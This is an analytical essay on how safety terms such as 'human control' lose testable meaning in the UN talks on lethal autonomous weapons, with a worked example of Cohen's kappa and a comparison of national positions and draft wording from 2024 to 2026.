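# How safety terms such as "human control" lose testable meaning in policy, and how to restore it

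## What makes a safety term testable

Engineers, diplomats and legislators all use terms such as "human control", "oversight", "predictability" and "loss of control" to discuss the safety of machines that act on their own, but they differ in how much of what they say can be checked. An engineer can report that an operator stops a system within two seconds in 99% of trials. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) drafts rules for weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. Its *Rolling text* (2025) says states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", a phrase that sets no time limit.

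Someone with a stopwatch could prove the engineer wrong. The report contains a property (the system stops), a way of observing it and a line between success and failure. It omits who the operators were, whether anyone jammed the radio link and how many trials there were, but a tester knows how to fill these gaps. The number of trials matters a lot, since 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 requires about 300 trials in a row without one.

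Nobody has settled what would count as a failure to be "timely". It is unclear when the time starts to run, or whether "timely" means soon enough for the operator or for the people near the target. The rest of the clause loosens the requirement further, because states may meet it through deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. A weapon that no person can stop, but that destroys itself after an hour, seems to comply. A drafter could make the clause testable by adding a time limit and a failure rate, though precision also has drawbacks.

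### Operational meaning

A term has operational meaning when people have agreed on which observations would show that it does or does not apply to a given system. A testable definition puts this in writing by stating the property, the evidence for it, and the result that counts as a pass or a failure.

The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for work on high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. It was then unclear what a statement of pressure meant, since no instrument could check it. Bridgman's answer, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

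Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a remote star through a long chain of inference. On Bridgman's strict view, these are three concepts that share a name. Physicists may keep the one name as long as any two of the methods give the same number wherever both work. The danger is that people keep using the word where no measurement is possible because, as Bridgman put it, "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff".

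That warning fits "control" rather well. On a test range, the word refers to specific operations: someone sends a command, the machine responds, and a log records the delay. A diplomat can then apply the word to a swarm of drones, or to a vessel that patrols for months out of radio contact. The sentence is still grammatical, but there may no longer be any observation that could show whether it is true.

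Operationalism did badly as a general theory of meaning. The standard objection is that a concept is more than one test, since people would still mean more by "length" than a single measuring procedure even if the whole world adopted it as the standard. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued that if the test is the concept, nobody can ask whether it is a good test. Carl Hempel, another philosopher, objected that a new concept for every procedure would fragment science into endless separate concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman later conceded that the original slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

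A more modest kind of definition survived, and it is more useful here. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, defined hunger as time since last feeding without denying that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of what a researcher will accept as evidence of the thing defined. A policy term needs no more than this. People can use the two-second stop to test a claim of human control without equating it with human control, as long as they agree beforehand which results would count against the claim.

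### Reliability and validity

A definition can include a test and still be a bad definition. It is reliable to the extent that independent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict, and valid to the extent that passing the test shows that what people care about is present.

The two-second stop test is reliable, since two people with stopwatches will rarely disagree, but its validity is harder to establish. In the group's last week of talks, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate raised the case of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. An operator in that position might pass the stop test every time without ever having had time to judge whether to stop. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a point of no return, after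 which nobody can call off the attack. The test therefore shows that the stop button works, but is weak evidence that the operator can use it well.

The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Whether an operator "really understood" an attack is a central question, but a panel of officers asked to judge it may well disagree.

How different is something one can measure. The share of cases on which two assessors agree is a flattering figure, because some of the agreement is luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

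κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each assessor kept the same overall rate of yes and no verdicts but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two assessors judge whether each of 100 weapon systems is "under human control". They agree that 40 are and that 20 are not. They disagree about the other 40, and each says yes to 20 of them.

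| | Assessor B: yes | Assessor B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Assessor A: no | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 60 of the 100 systems, so p_o is 0.60. Each says yes 60% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both say no in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes p_e 0.52. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17, which means their agreement is about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

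For 40 of the 100 systems, the verdict depends on who does the assessing, so a ministry that wants approval has a reason to choose an assessor likely to grant it. Poor reliability also limits validity. If there is a right answer for each system, one of the two assessors must be wrong every time they disagree. At least 40 of their 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

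Raw agreement misleads most when nearly everything passes. If two assessors each say yes nine times in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.17. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the assessors are right. Two assessors who both treat "there was a person in the room" as control will agree perfectly, and both can be wrong.

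An exercise of this kind would not be hard to set up for the wording in the UN drafts. The UN's disarmament office reports that a UN research institute scheduled four workshops during the final session, in which delegates could work through realistic combat scenarios and the legal questions they raise (UNODA, 2026). The workshops were for discussion, but if the delegates had first written down separate verdicts, someone could have computed a kappa to measure how well they agreed.

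### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

Assessors with the same evidence can disagree because of the wording, and wording goes wrong in different ways that need different repairs.

A vague term has borderline cases along a scale. Changes to a weapon, for example, range from trivial to total, and "substantially" does not mark a point between them. On 3 September 2026 the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a new draft that replaced words like "substantially" with "material". According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the earlier words carried "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". On its face, "material" does not mark a point on the scale either, but the hope is presumably that lawyers have more practice with it. The British delegation had told the United Nations group that materiality was the more familiar standard in legal reviews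 of weapons. A numerical threshold would remove more of the vagueness.

An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings, and setting a threshold does not resolve the ambiguity. For example, "control" can mean control over a weapon itself or over its effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. An artillery crew cannot steer an ordinary shell in flight, but it does choose where and when to fire, so the shell is under human control only in the second sense. The only way to remove the ambiguity is to state which sense the rule uses.

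Open texture, the possibility that even a well-defined word will meet a case nobody foresaw, is harder to repair. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term in 1945, imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Our rules for "cat" do not settle whether it is one. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy with a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but leaves roller skates in doubt. More drafting helps with the cases people can think of, but someone needs the authority to decide the rest. The drafters in Geneva seem to have known this, since the GGE on LAWS text describes an autonomous weapon "without prejudice to any future understanding".

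A legal term can have substantial meaning without a numerical threshold if a court has applied it often enough. Ukraine's delegate gave the example of the "reasonable military commander", a standard that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed and later practice reaffirmed. The drafts on autonomous weapons do not yet have such case law behind them.

### The forum and the law

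The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties, including all major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group's latest task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and France's delegate reminded colleagues in September 2026 that the result was not a treaty. The group adopted its report on 4 September. On 21 November the treaty's Review Conference opened a path towards an international agreement, though the United States and Russia were reluctant to make one binding, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path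 towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a text. That gives negotiators a reason to prefer phrases that every government can read in its own way. The campaign group Article 36 predicted in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states' use of the consensus procedure would weaken the draft. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Austria complained after the report's adoption that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Ukraine's delegate said that leaving control undefined "can be a deliberate strategy", but warned that some actors could use the gap to act against the law of armed conflict, so Ukraine wanted the draft to keep its criteria for control.

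International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states and people, not machines. Those who plan an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality), and they must take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). These duties depend on what planners could expect beforehand, so they do not require perfect prediction. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as an application of existing rules against indiscriminate attacks. Still, the law sets few numerical limits. The ICRC told the group that the draft's control measures set no "specific thresholds", such as a maximum area or duration,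 and that their details would vary from case to case.

Safety terms have lost testable meaning in several ways, both in the United Nations talks and in AI legislation. Governments can agree on a phrase such as "human control" and mean different things by it. Drafters can keep the phrase but remove some of the measures that gave it substance, as when the chair of the talks proposed dropping a limit on how many engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. Technical words can enter a legal text without a legal meaning, as Britain complained about "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Parties can dispute which machines a rule covers, and on the last day of the talks the chair had to state for the record that this depends on a weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. Negotiators can leave the test to a later document, as Australia did when it accepted one paragraph on the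 basis that future United Nations negotiations would set out how it works. Officials can also take a person's presence as proof of control, a risk Nigeria's delegate raised in warning against "nominal or ineffective human involvement".

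## How governments agreed on "human control" while meaning different things

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine fitted badly with that promise. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The doctrine called it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors, without asking anyone. It considered this "entirely legal" as long as someone could show that the system had properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict, though the ministry expected that to be difficult and expensive. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British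 campaign group Article 36, quoted both texts and asked the government to explain what it meant by control.

### Article 36's first proposal

The group wanted people to have meaningful control over each individual attack, and it gave a minimum list of what that takes.

The list first requires that the operator, and anyone else who plans the attack, have adequate knowledge of the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why the system has picked out a particular object. Second, a person must start the attack with a positive step, so a chance to object would not be enough. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack separately. One attack can include several target objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries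 out multiple attacks that each need a fresh assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects.

The action requirement is the easiest to test, because a log records whether somebody acted. But a person can easily meet it without controlling anything. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo Article 36 wrote for diplomats in November 2013, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Human control therefore depends mostly on whether the person has "adequate" information, and Article 36 gave no measure of adequacy.

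Article 36 did offer a real case to work from. A gun crew fires a sensor-fused shell over an area that a commander has chosen. The shell searches for something like the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 thought that if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, a commander should know what else is there and be able to apply the law. The group didn't specify limits in square metres or seconds. It asked governments to explain how they keep control over the weapons they already own, which would have been a good way to get such limits.

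### From the first meetings to the guiding principles

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) note in *Filling the Empty Box* that several states showed immediate interest in the phrase, which they had not shown in campaigners' call for a ban. At the first informal CCW meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" after "human control". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets), or over each attack. A manufacturer might show control over a weapon system once, before anyone buys it, with good design and a reliable off switch, whereas control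 over each attack requires somebody to act every time. The problem is ambiguity about what must be controlled rather than vagueness about how much control is enough, so setting a threshold would not fix it.

At the 2015 meeting, the Czech delegation said that decisions to end a life must remain under meaningful human control, and that the challenge was to establish what this would entail. Several other states doubted that the concept added anything because, according to the chair's report, they considered it "too vague, subjective and unclear".

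Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", itself described "meaningful" as mainly a sign that the necessary form of control still needed defining. Its paper for the April 2016 meeting pointed out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open (Article 36, 2016). The paper also added to the group's earlier requirements for information, human action and accountability. The technology itself now had to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and there had to be some potential for timely intervention after launch. Someone would still have to decide how much of each element was enough.

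The same paper raises a sharper worry about the word "attack". Humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack, but an attack has no fixed size. If a ministry treats a week of drone strikes across a province as one attack, a single human decision covers them all. The ministry still satisfies the rule, but the rule now requires far less human judgment.

In November 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, ten of which the expert group had agreed the year before. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people keep responsibility for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear. The closest is the principle on "human-machine interaction", which the group added in 2019. Under this principle, the interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages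 of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. A government that thinks programmers exercise the control can accept this wording as readily as one that wants a person to approve every strike. India's delegate told a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the elements agreed that month "build upon and concretize" these principles.

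### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense had its own phrase by November 2012, five months before Article 36 published its proposal. The department's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the wording. An official quoted by the department described the update as "a clarification, not a major change", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a missed opportunity to clear up the 2012 directive's ambiguities.

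The 2023 glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "operating state", but deliberately has no entry for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the appropriate level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

The directive does set an approval procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. At this second stage, they must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate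 levels of human judgment, although nobody has defined which levels are appropriate.

Other parts are much closer to an engineer's specification. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. A tester can set a time limit and a boundary and check whether the weapon stays within them. After fielding, any new operating state in the software needs its own tests. The under secretary for research oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in the weapon that isn't AI, along with minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

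The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming missiles or other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the 2023 version, which was then in force. Congress may also adopt the phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would require appropriate levels of human judgment by law.

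### Britain, Russia, China and the states that want a treaty

Britain kept its 2013 promise but saw no need to write it into international law. Article 36 (2015) reported that British representatives said no new law was necessary to prevent fully autonomous weapons. At the September 2026 meeting, Britain welcomed the expert group's consensus report but did not say what human control requires.

Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but added that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control". He also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia thus accepts the term but decides for itself what satisfies it. If each state decides what counts as control, no outside observer can report that a state has failed to exercise it.

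At the same United Nations meeting, China's delegate supported further rules within the convention and did not mention human control. China has been more specific about which weapons it finds unacceptable, a narrow class that nobody can stop once they start.

A majority of the treaty's parties have called for a legally binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Austria, one of the most active of them, insisted in September that people must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Panama regretted that the consensus report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

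Governments can support a treaty without agreeing on how to define human control. The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists the elements of control that governments had proposed as necessary. Under these proposals, people should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires. They should also be able to limit the weapon's tasks, targets, area, duration and scale, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. An inspector could check for several of these abilities, but the list sets no standard for how tight the limits must be. At least one government rejected the idea of a common standard, telling the Secretary-General that no single one would be appropriate.

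The African Group, by contrast, told the expert group that the name was unimportant and that "what matters is the substance and standards of that control", according to *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*.

### One weapon under several readings

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof describes how widely interpretations of the phrase could differ. One state might require informed human approval of each action a weapon takes, another might accept an operator who can watch and veto, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control. Crootof cites a blogger's account of a US delegate who implied something similar to the third interpretation in 2014.

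Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, are a good test case. The Israeli Harpy has been able to hunt radars since the early 1990s, and UNIDIR listed it in 2014 among weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target. Suppose a crew launches a similar munition into a square 20 kilometres on each side. It searches for up to two hours for signals from one type of military radar, and it dives on the first match without anyone looking at the radar first. The crew can call it back by radio unless the enemy jams the link.

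| Reading of "human control" | Does the munition satisfy it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | No | Nobody approves the radar it hits |
| A person can watch and veto | Only while the link works | Jamming |
| Programming is control | Yes | People chose the target type and the area |
| Article 36, 2013 | Probably not | The crew starts the attack but knows little about the radar's surroundings |
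| US Department of Defense, 2023 | Possibly, after two senior reviews | Officials' view of what is "appropriate" |
| Russia, 2026 | If the launching state says so | National rules |

Two officials applying the American definitions would probably agree on which review procedure the munition needs, even if they disagreed about whether it should pass. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and under the glossary a general class or a particular model does not count as a specific group. "Any radar of this type" is therefore too broad, so the munition is autonomous and goes to the senior reviewers. If the crew had selected one particular radar beforehand, the munition could have skipped that review. Some cases are still borderline, such as Just Security's example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation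 that scatters before the drones arrive.

Article 36's verdict depends on the size of the square. If it covers one square kilometre and the flight lasts five minutes, a crew might know enough about what is near the radar. Article 36 argued in a 2016 paper that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control. An assessor can use this to rank missions from more control to less, but not to identify the point at which a mission is no longer under human control.

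### The case for leaving the term open

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they choose because the parties can read it differently. There is a fairly good case for using such wording.

Leaving "human control" undefined kept governments in the talks, because under the CCW's consensus rule any government that disliked a precise definition could have ended the discussion by refusing it. A definition negotiated in 2014 would probably have been the weakest one that every military power could accept, and those powers would then have had little reason to reopen it. The undefined phrase also brought in people who could not have followed a technical text. UNIDIR valued it as a common language for governments and publics with very different levels of expertise.

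A vague agreement can also come before a precise one. Crootof points to the right to life, which states accepted as a principle although they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. The law of armed conflict has developed similarly. It prohibits weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, without defining either term precisely. Such rules prohibit the extreme cases immediately and leave less clear cases open to good-faith argument. According to Crootof, if governments add human control to the legal reviews they already carry out on new weapons, their practice will gradually clarify what the term means.

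Another reason to wait is that one rule may not suit every technology. Requiring a person to approve every action may work for a drone, but Crootof thinks it would be a dangerous impediment in cyber defence, where attacks arrive faster than anyone can read them.

The phrase "human control" does set some limits, though not very demanding ones. No state is likely to defend a weapon that moves without restriction and kills without reporting to anyone, and several states told the Secretary-General that nominal human input is not enough.

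Crootof did want to limit the vagueness, with what she called an interpretive floor. This floor is existing humanitarian law on distinction, proportionality and precautions, not a minimum amount of human control. States may read "meaningful human control" differently as long as no reading weakens those protections. Her main concern was readings that are too strict. One group of roboticists and other experts had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. That requirement would outlaw many ordinary projectiles, and it might push a commander to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided weapon would kill fewer people.

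In practice, Crootof's minimum standard works mainly as a limit on how much control a rule may demand. It would rule out requiring human approval for every strike wherever that requirement led to deaths. It would rule out the reading that programming alone is enough only if that reading led to unlawful attacks, so most of the disagreement over the radar-hunting munition remains. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had argued that a duty of human control would avoid a gap in accountability. Crootof disagreed, because an informed operator can launch a well-tested weapon that then does something terrible and unforeseen. Nobody in that case has acted wilfully, so nobody is liable under international criminal law.

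### What happens when the details come due

Critics of constructive ambiguity usually object that it postpones the dispute, and that each party later claims its own reading was the agreed one. Landmines, Crootof's own example of productive vagueness, illustrate the problem. Campaigners argued that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines. The United States relied on the same rule to argue that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such.

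The same thing has begun to happen with human control. By 2016 some scholars had concluded from the lack of opposition that meaningful human control was already customary law and so bound every state. Ten years later, Russia supported human control in a form that binds it only to obligations it has chosen, and both sides can argue their positions without misquoting anyone.

The delay also favors states that field weapons, because without an agreed test each state decides for itself whether people control the weapons it uses. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly choose and strike targets by itself. Russia's position is that it decides what counts as human control over the V2U.

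The hope that practice will fill in the details needs evidence more than any other part of the defence, and little is public. Practice can settle what a word means only if other governments can see it. Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain published neither its legal reviews of weapons nor its rules of engagement. In September 2026 the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and India suggested that the expert group could host such discussions. If governments described how they would handle the same radar-hunting munition, with the area, flight time and state of the radio link specified, they could at least see how much their positions differ.

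## How the human control requirement changed between drafts, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the expert group tried to word the human control requirement so that every party to the treaty could accept it. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, reissued a working draft, called the rolling text, as the talks went on. According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), the group was meant to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It finished on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, and by then the requirement had lost several parts that an assessor could have used.

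The table below follows the requirement through the main versions. Digital Watch describes the ban in the earliest version, the ICRC traces a limit on targets back to May 2025, and UNODA (2026) lists the 2026 versions. Paragraph numbers shift so often that "paragraph 36" meant three different things in the last week alone.

| Version | Where the requirement stood | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
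| 8 November 2024 | Rolling text | A ban on weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text, Box III | Measures that included a limit to "military objectives by nature" |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text, Box III, paragraphs 6 and 7 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed"; states "should ensure" it through five measures |
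| 7 July 2026 | Draft report, paragraph 36 | Human judgement and control, with four measures; no limit to military objectives by nature |
| Chair's suggestions, final session | Paragraphs 36 to 38 | "Control and human judgement", direct or indirect; factors of context; measures |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report, paragraphs 35 to 37 | The same package, reworded as a compromise |
| Final report | Measures in paragraph 36 | "Control and human judgement", required for compliance with humanitarian law |

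The chair issued one more rolling text on 5 June 2026, before he recast the whole thing as a draft report with numbered paragraphs.

### From a ban to a statement of need

An assessor could check a weapon against the ban in the November 2024 version before anyone fired it. For the radar-hunting munition in the earlier example, which searches a 20-kilometre square for up to two hours, the assessor would ask whether it operates without human control. Assessors would disagree about the answer because governments read "human control" so differently, but the question is about the munition, and if the answer were "yes", the ban would apply to it.

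By December 2025, control had become a means of complying with international law. Under the GGE on LAWS text of that month, human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with that law. A government can therefore argue that its control was sufficient because its attacks were lawful. To dispute this, a critic has to show that an attack was unlawful, which makes the control clause redundant.

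A ban on use without human control could still be inferred from the draft. Lawful use needs control, and only lawful use is permitted, so use without control is prohibited. This reasoning is valid, and supporters of the clause may well have read it this way. But the clause requires only "context-appropriate" control. If that means the amount of control that makes an attack lawful in a given context, the requirement is circular, and an assessor can't use it to determine how much control an attack needs.

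The qualifier could still have some testable meaning if someone spelled out the contexts. For example, a rule might allow a longer search over open sea than over a town and set a numerical limit for each. The chair's suggestions in the final session went part of the way by listing the contextual factors in a separate paragraph. Canada's delegate, who wanted to keep that paragraph, told the United Nations meeting that circumstances determine how much control people need and whether it should be direct or indirect. That is sensible military advice, but a list of factors without values lets whoever applies it decide what control is required.

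### "Shall", "must" and "should"

A rule's legal force doesn't determine whether it can be tested. "States should ensure that the weapon stops within 30 seconds" would be easier to test than "States must ensure appropriate control", even though it would be weaker law. The change from "must" to "should" therefore doesn't make a property harder to observe, but it does change what happens after a failure and gives governments less reason to agree on what counts as one.

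The December 2025 text mixed mandatory and advisory wording. It prohibited some uses outright, such as attacks on civilians, but used "should" for states' duty to ensure human judgement and control through the listed measures. Under the next paragraph, these measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use. A state therefore had to consider the measures but did not have to adopt them, and a memo in a file would probably have been enough to comply.

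The December draft said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph from his revised draft because of the verb. When he presented the revision to the United Nations meeting on 3 September 2026, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. He thought "should" would be worse, since it might weaken duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiators. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia wished the draft had covered transfers and the risk that weapons end up in other hands.

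There was a similar dispute over whether every measure was required. Bangladesh's delegate complained that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC held that every measure was required for every autonomous weapon, even though the details would vary. Canada said the measures were neither existing obligations nor a cumulative list. A weapon with a time limit and a boundary but no way for anyone to deactivate it would therefore fail on the ICRC's reading, but might pass on Canada's if the context made the other limits sufficient.

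### Where the word "human" went

The word order of the clause's central phrase changed twice. The November 2024 version had "human control and judgement", the 2025 drafts had "human judgement and control", and the chair's suggestions in the final session had "control and human judgement". In the first two versions, "human" can describe both nouns, but in the last it follows "control" and describes only "judgement".

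Israel's delegate welcomed the change. Israel had objected to the 2025 wording because it presented judgement and control as one concept, so readers might conclude that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel accepted that the wording could be read in other ways but thought it strongly suggested this reading. In its view, people can exercise judgement by designing a system, setting its operating limits, planning a mission and deciding to activate the system, without supervising every stage.

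Britain supported the new order for a different reason. Its delegate argued that control by a person at one moment is only one of many kinds of control that armed forces rely on, and that focusing narrowly on that moment would miss the rest. In Britain's view, the law requires a human judgement about the expected effects of an attack, which the armed forces then carry out through controls on the weapon and its use.

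The United States concentrated on the adjacent paragraph, about which body of law applies. The December text referred to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. The American delegation proposed narrower wording about the law that applies in armed conflict, and Britain and Canada supported it. Israel also objected to the broader phrase, arguing that it could bring in duties from other branches of law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the final report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Russia still wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

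Israel's worry had some basis, since another part of the December draft called for judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon. But the listed measures hardly supported a duty of constant supervision. Under them, people set target types, area and duration before launch. In flight, a self-destruct timer satisfied the deactivation measure, and the measure on mission parameters called for a person only if the system was going to change them significantly.

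Supporters of the older wording gave several replies. Panama's delegate said that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion, and that without it nobody could tell who was responsible for a war crime. Portugal insisted that control is inherently human. The ICRC thought the objection was to something the law does not require, since controlling a weapon's effects usually means deciding in advance where, when and against what it may operate. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to add "human" to both nouns.

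Ireland tried to strengthen the requirement with an amendment under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate, thinking of air defence engagements that last seconds, answered that this would amount to constant control and contradict the idea of autonomy.

How much the new order weakens the requirement depends on the surrounding sentences. An engineer would say that a munition that turns back whenever it reaches a programmed boundary is under control, even if nobody is watching. Under "control and human judgement", that might count as the control, and a planning decision from the week before might count as the human judgement. The chair's suggestions partly guarded against this by describing control as something that human beings exercise, which is why Greece accepted the new order despite preferring the old one. But the suggestions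 allowed them to exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that "indirectly" would let their role become remote or procedural. An assessor would need to know how indirect human control can be and still meet the requirement.

The new word order seems to have lasted. On the evening of the adoption, Türkiye's delegate was still referring to "control and human judgement" throughout the text. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation of the need for human control and judgement. But the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control had dropped out. Both descriptions are defensible if the text requires control but applies "human" only to judgement.

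### What else dropped out

The final report does not mention ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch. This omission makes little difference to testing. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports from the chair's January briefing that the December draft had already separated law from ethics. A person had to assess the legal obligations, whereas ethics needed only "due regard", and it is hard to think of an observation that would show a lack of due regard. Still, many people object to a machine deciding whom to kill even when the killing is lawful, and a test based on the final text would not cover that objection.

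The group also removed the references to design and development, which is a greater loss for testers. Control depends heavily on choices that engineers make years before an attack, such as whether a weapon has a timer or records its own decisions. During development, an inspector can run the same scenario a hundred times and ask for changes, but after an attack there is only one event to examine, often in a place no inspector can reach. Legal reviews of new weapons, which the final report still covers, may restore some of what was lost. However, the group also removed four engineering terms, including "predictability", that would have specified what reviewers should look for.

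Human Rights Watch adds that the group narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. This removes standards that a weapon could fail to meet. Humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, but the ICRC has warned that police and other security forces might also use autonomous weapons against people. Human rights law would govern that use, and it allows such force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon could therefore satisfy the control clause and still be unacceptable for police use.

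Earlier drafts would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which are objects that humanitarian law lets armed forces attack because of what they are, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This restriction was one of the most testable items, but it was dropped before the final session. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or current use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that identifies the bus by its shape can't detect from that shape that the soldiers have got off.

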